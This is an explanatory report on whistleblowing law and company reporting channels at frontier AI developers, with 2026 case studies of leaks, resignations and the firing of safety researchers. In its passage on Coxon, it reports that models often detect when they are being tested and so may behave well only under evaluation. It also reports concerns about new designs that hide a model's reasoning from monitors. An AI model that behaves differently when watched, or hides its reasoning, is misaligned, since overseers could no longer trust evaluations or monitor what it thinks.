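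The Act also allows a worker to tell a journalist, but under stricter conditions. She must not act for personal gain, and going to the press has to be reasonable. She usually needs to have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The conditions are looser if the matter is exceptionally serious. A DeepMind researcher whose managers had ignored her warning could therefore have a claim after speaking to a newspaper, whereas an American colleague covered only by SB 53 would not.

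If a British employer dismisses an employee for making a protected disclosure, a tribunal can award compensation with no upper limit. The employee can also ask, within seven days of the dismissal, for an order that continues their pay until the hearing.

The Act cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. The exception for such disclosures in Neel Nanda's secret agreement with Anthropic therefore only repeated a right he already had under British law. But the Act does not free a former employee to criticise a company in general terms, so Google's lifelong ban could still cover someone who called its strategy reckless.

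Two recent British reforms limit NDAs, but neither covers warnings about dangerous AI. Since October 2025, an NDA cannot stop victims of crime from speaking to the police, lawyers and certain others. Once the government brings the relevant section into force, the Employment Rights Act 2025 will go further and cancel terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination.

### The laws compared

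| Law | Who is covered | Harm or breach that qualifies | Permitted recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, or covered colleague who can investigate | Damages, legal fees and temporary court orders |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Breach of the law | Government agency, manager, or colleague who can investigate | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
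| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor, or a public body, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 315 | As in California, plus the state emergency agency | No right to sue under SB 315 itself |
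| Illinois Whistleblower Act | All employees | Breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger | Government agency, supervisor or board member; no stated limit for breaches of SB 315 from January 2027 | Claim under the Whistleblower Act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders, former staff and some relatives | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | Company or authority; the public under certain conditions | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
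| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Crime, breach of a legal duty, or likely danger to health or safety, among others | Employer, lawyer or prescribed person; the press under stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation, and pay until the hearing in some cases |

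## Company reporting channels and independent support for insiders

Even where the law protects an internal report, the company decides who reads it, who investigates it and what the employee hears back. OpenAI's rules are the easiest to examine in detail because the company has published two versions, a three-page policy in October 2024 and a 13-page replacement in January 2026.

### A report's path through OpenAI

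Suppose the safety tester works at OpenAI. The company would prefer that she first raise the skipped test in ordinary meetings, because it regards resolving safety concerns as "a high context endeavor". If she is uncomfortable doing that, or if it doesn't resolve her concern, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel run by Compliance. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, the month before Vox revealed the company's exit agreements.

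OpenAI then has to decide whether the report concerns misconduct or an "AI safety concern". Misconduct includes intentionally breaching its policies on safe testing, but OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so the skipped test could be either. OpenAI investigates misconduct, aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. It sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern and says the review is not a formal investigation. If the tester has evidence that someone skipped the test on purpose, she should therefore say so.

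OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it can send the reporter questions through the reporting line without learning their name. Colleagues could still guess who wrote the report. In 2024, OpenAI forbade staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 policy does not include that ban, though the company still promises to "respect your request for anonymity".

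Compliance reviews a safety concern with subject experts. They ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which is different from asking whether the decision was safe. If a senior manager cancelled the test after a proper discussion, Compliance could close the matter as a business decision. This is still an improvement on 2024, when OpenAI referred complaints about launches to the teams responsible for them.

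The reviewers can also send a concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the tester cannot require them to. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no direct route to the committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, no appeal and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. Compliance tells her when the review ends and shares the result "to the extent appropriate".

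If she is still worried, she may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The authorities named in the policy, including Congress and the California attorney general, are all public bodies. Outside evaluators such as METR are not, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The company could therefore protect her for sending the test log to the attorney general but discipline her for showing it to METR. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators. That score is too harsh, because the policy does allow reports to regulators, but the lack of protection for reports to safety bodies mattered three months later, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues.

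### When the company's lawyers receive the report

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, its legal department ran the email address for reporting concerns. At xAI, the compliance or legal department oversees whistleblowing, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

A company lawyer represents the company. If the tester tells him about the skipped test, he may see a breach of the law that could lead to a fine. He might press managers to run the test, since ignoring a known breach would make the company's position worse. But he could also advise them to put as little as possible in writing. If the company later dismissed her and she sued, his department would help defend the company. It might claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, over its discussions of her report, and she could lose the best evidence of why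 managers turned against her. AIWI points out that OpenAI's 2026 policy does not rule out such a claim.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who do not have to report complaints to the government. OpenAI reduced this conflict of interest by putting Compliance in charge of its internal channel, but AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives. In misconduct cases, a security lawyer may still lead the investigation, and the investigator agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager".

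An employee may also be unable to enforce the company's promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no legal rights unless it is written to do so, and that at-will employment terms probably override it. In practice, the employee has to rely on the statutes for protection.

### The other companies' rules

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The tester could use the whistleblowing policy if Anthropic had promised the test in the Responsible Scaling Policy. For other safety concerns, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system and a general forum.

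Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by the summer of 2026. Most of what outsiders know about their policies comes from codes of conduct and the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Who receives reports | What staff can report | Retaliation | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Managers, HR, Legal or an anonymous line | Misconduct, with complaints about launches referred to the teams responsible | Banned | None |
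| OpenAI, 2026 | Mainly Compliance for safety concerns; several teams for misconduct | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Banned, with examples | Two business days to acknowledge and 30 days for an update, for misconduct only |
| Anthropic | An anonymous channel run by an outside provider | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Banned, with examples | None that the institute credited |
| Google DeepMind (own account) | Board, ethics officer, Legal, HR or an outside party | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other safety concerns and misleading claims about AI | Banned, including blacklisting and lawsuits | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 for an update, 90 for an outcome |
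| Meta (planned AI channel) | A governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers | Banned under its code of conduct | None that the institute credited |
| xAI (own account) | Managers, Legal or HR | Breaches of law | Promised protection, with no forms of retaliation named | None |

Google DeepMind's rules look the strongest, but outsiders, including researchers comparing job offers, cannot read or check them. Meta's plan has an obvious flaw, because if the tester complained that the Chief AI Officer had cancelled the test, her report would end up with him.

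None of these companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. Publishing such information is common elsewhere. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among the large companies that are open about their reporting systems, though it does not grade Microsoft's policy. Such openness does not guarantee that a report succeeds, as Shane Jones found at Microsoft before he went to the Federal Trade Commission.

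### How independent graders scored the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. It took most of them from the EU Whistleblower Directive, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and ISO 37002, an international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, and added some about AI. A company gets 0 on any criterion for which the institute finds no information. The averages below come from the July 2025 and late 2025 editions of its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and from the July 2026 index.

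| Company | July 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google's score more than tripled in the second half of 2025 although it had published no new policy, most likely because the institute began to count the company's survey answers, which are hard to verify. In late 2025 Google said in the survey that it broadly protected staff who went outside the company after internal channels had failed. The question gave accredited journalists as an example of whom staff might contact. Google also said in the survey that its contracts contained clauses limiting public disclosure. It still received 10 out of 10 in the 2026 index for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. An employee whose contract bans her from criticising Google for life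 would take a risk by relying on that score.

The institute also gave OpenAI 0 in 2026 on whether investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, although OpenAI's policy describes this feature. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. The differences between the top three companies are too small to guide a decision, though the gap between them and xAI is probably real. It is more useful to know that no company earned any points for checking for retaliation for a year after a case, measuring how well its system works, or having an outsider certify it.

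AIWI examined OpenAI's policy in more depth, assessing the 2024 version against the EU Directive and Transparency International's principles with help from legal scholars and the convenor of ISO 37002. It sent its findings to OpenAI and later found that the 2026 version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the changes. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, while the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI third. AIWI compared published policies, whereas the institute also gave credit for policies that outsiders could not read.

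### Whether insiders know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and concluded that a large share did not know or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One insider said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which would deter the people who needed it.

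These accounts are plausible, but they cannot show how common distrust is, because AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to a whistleblower group. However, AIWI said in *Call on AI Companies* that conversations with individuals had left it with an "okay" impression of at least one company's system.

A survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University could give a better answer. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep outsiders from answering, AIWI controls where it recruits, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes inconsistent responses. In June 2026, AIWI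 was still recruiting respondents and had published no results or sample size. AIWI promises respondents that it collects no metadata, but also says that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. It should clarify this because the most cautious insiders are the hardest to reach.

Companies could measure trust more easily because they have a list of all their staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

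### Help from outside the company

A support organisation can help the tester before she decides whether to report anything. AIWI, founded in 2024 and hosted by a German whistleblower charity, accepts messages through the encrypted app Signal, encrypted email and an online form. She can reach the form through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from. She should use her own phone and home network, because her employer may monitor its devices.

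AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with specialised non-profits and with lawyers who work for free. A lawyer can read an insider's employment contract and equity terms, tell her which statutes cover her concern, and explain what evidence she may lawfully keep. The advice on evidence matters at OpenAI, which counts taking documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". A tester who emails herself a test log before getting advice could give the company a reason unrelated to her warning to dismiss her.

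She may also be unsure whether the skipped test matters. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an insider anonymously question independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together, without revealing confidential information. She could ask how much a cyberattack test adds when a company has already run certain others, without naming the company or the model or sharing the results. But an expert who has not seen the evidence cannot confirm that the model is dangerous, and a very specific question might reveal who is asking.

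AIWI also offers grants for whistleblowers' legal defence. These can keep a wealthy employer from winning just because the whistleblower runs out of savings, but they would not replace millions of dollars in lost equity.

Other groups have helped whistleblowers for longer or in more industries. Psst supports people in the tech industry, Whistleblower Aid provides lawyers, and The Signals Network helps people whose disclosures have reached the press. Psst, The Signals Network and the National Whistleblower Center backed AIWI's campaign for AI companies to publish their policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

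### Whether to report internally first

Reporting a concern inside the company first has advantages. If an employee thinks a test was skipped, a colleague may know that another team ran it under a different name, which would settle the matter within minutes. If nobody ran it, a manager can order it that afternoon, while a regulator might need weeks to understand the request. Internal reporting also keeps the details of a possible cyberattack among people who already have access to them.

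The statistics on each side of this argument are weaker than they look. AIWI notes that about three-quarters of the award recipients in the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 report had first tried to fix the problem internally. This figure shows where whistleblowers start, but it leaves out everyone whose company listened, because they had no need to go to the agency. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 90% of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than any other route.

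A 2020 George Washington University study offers better evidence that internal channels can work. It covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, and companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The channels may not account for the whole difference, since staff at well-run companies may report more because they trust their employer. Fines also don't measure dangers from legal conduct.

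AIWI suggests that an insider ask how likely senior managers are to be unaware of the problem. If the tester's manager skipped the test to meet a deadline and hid it, the company's leaders may be glad to know, and an internal report could work well. If those leaders approved skipping the test, they would learn only that she objects.

An independent recipient is more useful in the second situation, but only if it stays independent after receiving the report. A hotline run by an outside contractor can protect her name and still pass the case to the executives she is complaining about. An independent body with technical staff and a legal right to see the company's records could check her claim itself, but no frontier developer has set up a channel like that. For now, if she suspects that her leaders approved the decision, she would be wise to see a lawyer before telling anyone at work, and then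 to report to a regulator and the company at the same time.

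## Leaks to journalists and public resignations

If the safety tester's company and a regulator both ignore her, she can still turn to the public. She can give a journalist evidence without being named, or resign and explain under her own name why she left.

### How an anonymous tip becomes a story

An employee who chooses to go to a journalist can contact many reporters on Signal using details they publish. Nolan (2026), for example, gives hers below the article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

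Before the tester sends the test log, she and the reporter should agree on how he may use it. He might promise to call her "a person familiar with the company's testing" rather than "a safety tester", which could describe only a handful of people. She needs that promise first, because he may feel free to use anything she told him before he made it.

The reporter then has to confirm that she works where she says and that the log is genuine. He can ask about details only staff would know, or compare the log with other company documents. He will also look for a second source. Another employee who saw for herself that nobody ran the test would corroborate the story much better than one who heard about it from the tester.

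Careful reporters state how many people support each claim. A New York Times report from September 2026, republished in The Irish Times, drew on accounts from a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six people said that workers were urging executives to pause development. Only two said the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed together to slow down, though few employees would hear about such a legal concern.

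Before publishing, the reporter normally asks the company to respond. The company might prove that the test took place, which would save him from printing a false story. But the company also learns from his questions that someone has talked, and may learn which document he has. Companies often don't respond at first. OpenAI did not comment in time for Vox's first story about its exit agreements, yet it dropped its threat to cancel equity within a week.

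The reporter also has to decide how much evidence to print. If he publishes the log, readers can judge it for themselves, but the company's investigators can study it too. If he only describes it, the source is safer, but readers have to trust the reporter's account.

### What protects a source and what exposes her

A source is safest when many other people could have leaked the same information. Anthropic has to share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so the list of readers alone would not identify someone who leaked one. If only four people knew about a skipped test, the company could quickly question all of them.

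A company can narrow the list of suspects by checking computer records of who opened, copied or printed a file. It can also give each reader a slightly different version, so that a quotation in the press shows which copy was leaked. The tester could avoid some of this risk by describing the log from memory, but the reporter would then have less to verify.

Companies look for leakers. Wiblin cites Wall Street Journal reporting that suggests OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 began with a leak investigation. The reporter's promise of secrecy gives the tester some protection, but a court may order the reporter to name her, and the promise does not bind any friend or colleague she has told.

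If a company identifies an employee as a journalist's source, US law probably won't protect her from being fired. Whistleblower statutes specify who may receive a protected report, usually regulators, other officials and managers, but rarely journalists. There is some reason for this restriction, because a regulator can check a mistaken report in private, while a mistaken news story can damage a company before anyone corrects it. Instructions for an attack also can't be taken back once they are published.

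If the skipped test broke California's AI safety law, the tester's company could not lawfully punish her for sending the log to the state attorney general, but it could dismiss her for sending the same log to a newspaper. The new AI law in Illinois may be an exception.

### Leaks from AI companies in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately became public. By Wiblin's account, the federal government could have halted the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have had to show that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have had to defer to the regulator. Any order would have expired after 45 days unless the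 government proved its case again.

The draft was less clear about whether states would keep their power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It listed that power, apparently as something they would lose, but did not connect the clause to the part that overrode state law, so on a literal reading the states would have kept it. Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to take the power away, which is plausible because the clause otherwise has no obvious purpose.

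Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the bill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed poor communication. The leak led the company to promise a rewrite of the language on state law. According to Wiblin, it had so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches (ways to shut a model down), but not to let them halt a model themselves, which was the issue that worried him most.

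Wiblin, a critic, urged Anthropic's staff to oppose the bill, but he accepts that the company had reason to fear giving federal officials wide discretion, because some members of the Trump administration were hostile to the company. The leak is useful even to readers who don't share his opinion, because they can compare his reading with the text. But if an employee leaked the draft, she would have had little legal protection, even under a statute that protected disclosures to the press, because it is legal for a company to propose a weak bill.

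**Altman's staff meeting.** A leak about a meeting is harder to check than a leaked document because there may be no written record. In September 2026, two people who attended an OpenAI staff meeting told the New York Times that Sam Altman was willing to slow development alongside rival companies. Bloomberg had reported the meeting earlier. Within days Altman publicly supported a slower pace, which suggests that the leak was accurate and exposed little he wanted to hide. Companies sometimes benefit when their private statements become public, so an anonymous source isn't necessarily defying their employer.

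The same New York Times report quoted messages that Anthropic employees exchanged after their colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote. Another thought it was good that he had taken "the group chat" public. Because employees wrote these messages to each other and not for an interview, where they might exaggerate, the messages are good evidence that Coxon's fears were familiar inside the company, though not that the fears were correct.

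### People who resigned and spoke

When someone resigns publicly, readers can ask what her job let her see and what she stands to gain, which they cannot do with an anonymous source. They may still have little to verify. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture, for example, was a judgement. William Saunders made a more specific claim when he told senators that the company had long periods of weak security. He brought no stolen files, but a senator could have asked OpenAI for its security records from those periods.

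Nolan reports that until 2026 most of this criticism was aimed at OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely avoided it. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that a safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier that year to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger. At Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch wrote in September that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", but he left the next month over the company's military work.

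| Person | What he disclosed | What he gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Judgement that the company would not behave responsibly | His job; he also put about $1.7 million of vested equity at risk | OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, and he organised the right-to-warn letter |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Judgement about its safety culture | A senior post | Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements the same month |
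| William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, September 2024 | Facts about weak security, without technical detail | He had already left | Senators heard his request for legal protection, but Congress had not passed a law by December 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Judgement about the AI race and an account of what colleagues believed | His job and unvested equity | Colleagues supported him publicly, and he testified in New York |
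| Andreas Kirsch, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Judgement about military work, and a contract clause that banned criticism | His job | Existing contracts did not change |

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he believed it was more open about AI safety. After incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, he took his concerns to his bosses.

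Mint reports that he considered a safety role in his last weeks, while the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had already moved to safety research a week before he resigned. He decided that even this work would make him "complicit in the race".

He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

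#### What he claimed

Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to build superintelligence first because no competitor would be as responsible. He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he called for more coordination between companies and suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary.

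These claims were mostly about what people believed and why they kept going. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the researcher did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. This candour made him more believable, but it also left a regulator with no skipped test or broken promise to investigate.

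Coxon's most concrete observation was that models often detect when they are being tested, which he called "a daily fact" of working with them. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. An outside evaluator with access to the models could check Coxon's observation without relying on his opinion of the race.

Supporters and critics both called Coxon a whistleblower. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label because he was repeating in public what researchers say in private, without revealing company secrets. Near and Miceli's definition requires a wrongful practice under the employer's control, but not a secret. No single company controls the AI race, although each decides how fast to train its own models. Coxon fits better under the broader definition that includes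 danger.

Some AI enthusiasts saw Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided by himself to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who helped to spread his posts. One of them, Kokotajlo, told him that leaving was right. Their advice and help with publicity are poor evidence that anyone else planned his resignation.

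#### His equity and contracts

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He would have reached the six-month mark in early November, shortly before the company went public. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) describes his shares as not "fully" vested, but he told Mills that none had vested. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had put vested equity at risk, Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned.

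Coxon also kept equity from his time at OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in a company he was attacking, and OpenAI still controlled who could take part in its share sales. At Stanford University on 9 November he called the stake "blood money" but explained that he liked money. People ridiculed him on social media, and a few days later he promised to give the stake's full value to unnamed AI safety organisations. If he keeps the promise, those organisations will gain from any rise in OpenAI's share price instead of him.

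A non-disparagement clause would probably not have stopped his post, since OpenAI had dropped such clauses from its standard paperwork and Anthropic exempted safety concerns from its own. Publishing internal test results from either company would have been much riskier, because confidentiality terms normally continue after an employee leaves.

#### Colleagues and companies respond

Two Anthropic employees publicly supported some of Coxon's claims while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, wrote that Coxon was "correct here". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His agreement was narrower than it first appears, because his estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction covered the next ten years, while Coxon had written about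 the end of the decade.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. Insiders' estimates range from just over 10% to 70%, so working at a frontier developer is evidently not enough to determine how great the danger is.

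Coxon's post brought their fears to a much larger audience, but the fears were not new. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, Nolan reports. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

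It also encouraged staff to organise. Two days later Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people wondering whether to quit also consider what leverage they would have if they stayed.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower improvement of AI models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. The essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have hastened it, but he was probably not its main cause, because the Hugging Face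 attack had already alarmed staff across the industry.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

Coxon's effect on Congress is also easy to overstate. The FRONTIER Act and a bill requiring AI companies to build kill switches both dated from July. A third bill was announced the day after he resigned, but its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face.

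#### Testimony in New York

On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control to AI on the current path. He thought a kill switch, which the council was considering, might help in the short term, but that frontier development had to slow down.

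The council was also considering protections for whistleblowers. One of Menin's proposals would give them part of any fine or penalty that the city recovered from an AI company after a reported violation, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Coxon's original post would have earned him nothing, because it did not identify a violation. The safety tester might qualify for a share if the city's rules covered the skipped test.

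The hearing made companies answer questions in public. A legislature may be able to compel a company to answer, rather than relying on embarrassment as a viral post does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that they could be subpoenaed. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know how likely a catastrophe was, but that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and Menin planned to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

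Coxon made a more specific allegation on 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, at a protest outside its headquarters. He accused the company of planning to let AI autonomously build its own successors as early as 2027, and said the company should refuse to do so. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and its record share offering had gone ahead despite two months of warnings.

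### Opinion, evidence and legal risk

Going public is the fastest way to be heard. Coxon reached a huge audience within a day. The 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's contracts had led to no public penalty by December 2026, but senators wrote to the company within weeks of newspaper reports about the complaint. Press disclosures can therefore put pressure on a company and alert officials who might otherwise have missed the issue.

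But a quick warning is not necessarily convincing. Trump could call the danger a hoax without having to explain away a test result or an internal memo. Coxon's claims about what insiders believed held up better because Hubinger, Marks and the leaked messages supported them. An unknown employee whose colleagues stayed silent would have been easier to ignore.

The safety tester has a fact that could be checked, so she faces a different choice. If she resigns and writes only that her company is reckless, she reveals no secrets, but the company can reply that it takes safety seriously, and readers must decide whom to believe. If she writes that it released a model without the cyberattack test it had promised, reporters can ask whether the test took place, but the company may sue her for breach of confidence. If she gives them the log, the company will find it much harder to deny her account,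 but it could also accuse her of taking documents or revealing trade secrets.

The log is most useful to investigators, and the law protects her better if she gives it to them. With a lawyer's help, she could send it to the attorney general and tell the public only that the company had skipped a promised test. She could still lose her job or face a lawsuit over the public statement, so she would have to decide whether publicity was worth that risk. But reporters could then ask the company about the skipped test and ask the attorney general what he had done with the evidence.

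## Dismissals, proof of retaliation and the chilling effect

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Unlike Jacob Coxon when he left Anthropic, they could not choose the day they left or what they said about it. They believe OpenAI punished them for pressing it on safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. A court would have to determine which side is right and whom the researchers had been talking to.

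### Three researchers and a leak inquiry

The fullest account is a syndicated Wall Street Journal investigation, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes while it works through a problem. They argued that developers should preserve these notes because people can read them to see how a model makes its decisions. Wang was a co-author and, according to the letter the three later published, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

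In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies discussed new model designs that would allow longer reasoning with less of it written down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs of the attack, so Korbak's work also brought him into contact with Greenblatt.

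On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", and within weeks OpenAI was looking for a leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing such information with anyone outside the company.

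### What OpenAI told them

The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and each describes hearing something different.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He had talked to Greenblatt on the company's Slack as well as on Signal. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, he wrote that he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

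In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property.

Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

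OpenAI says the three safety researchers broke its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It also said it had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

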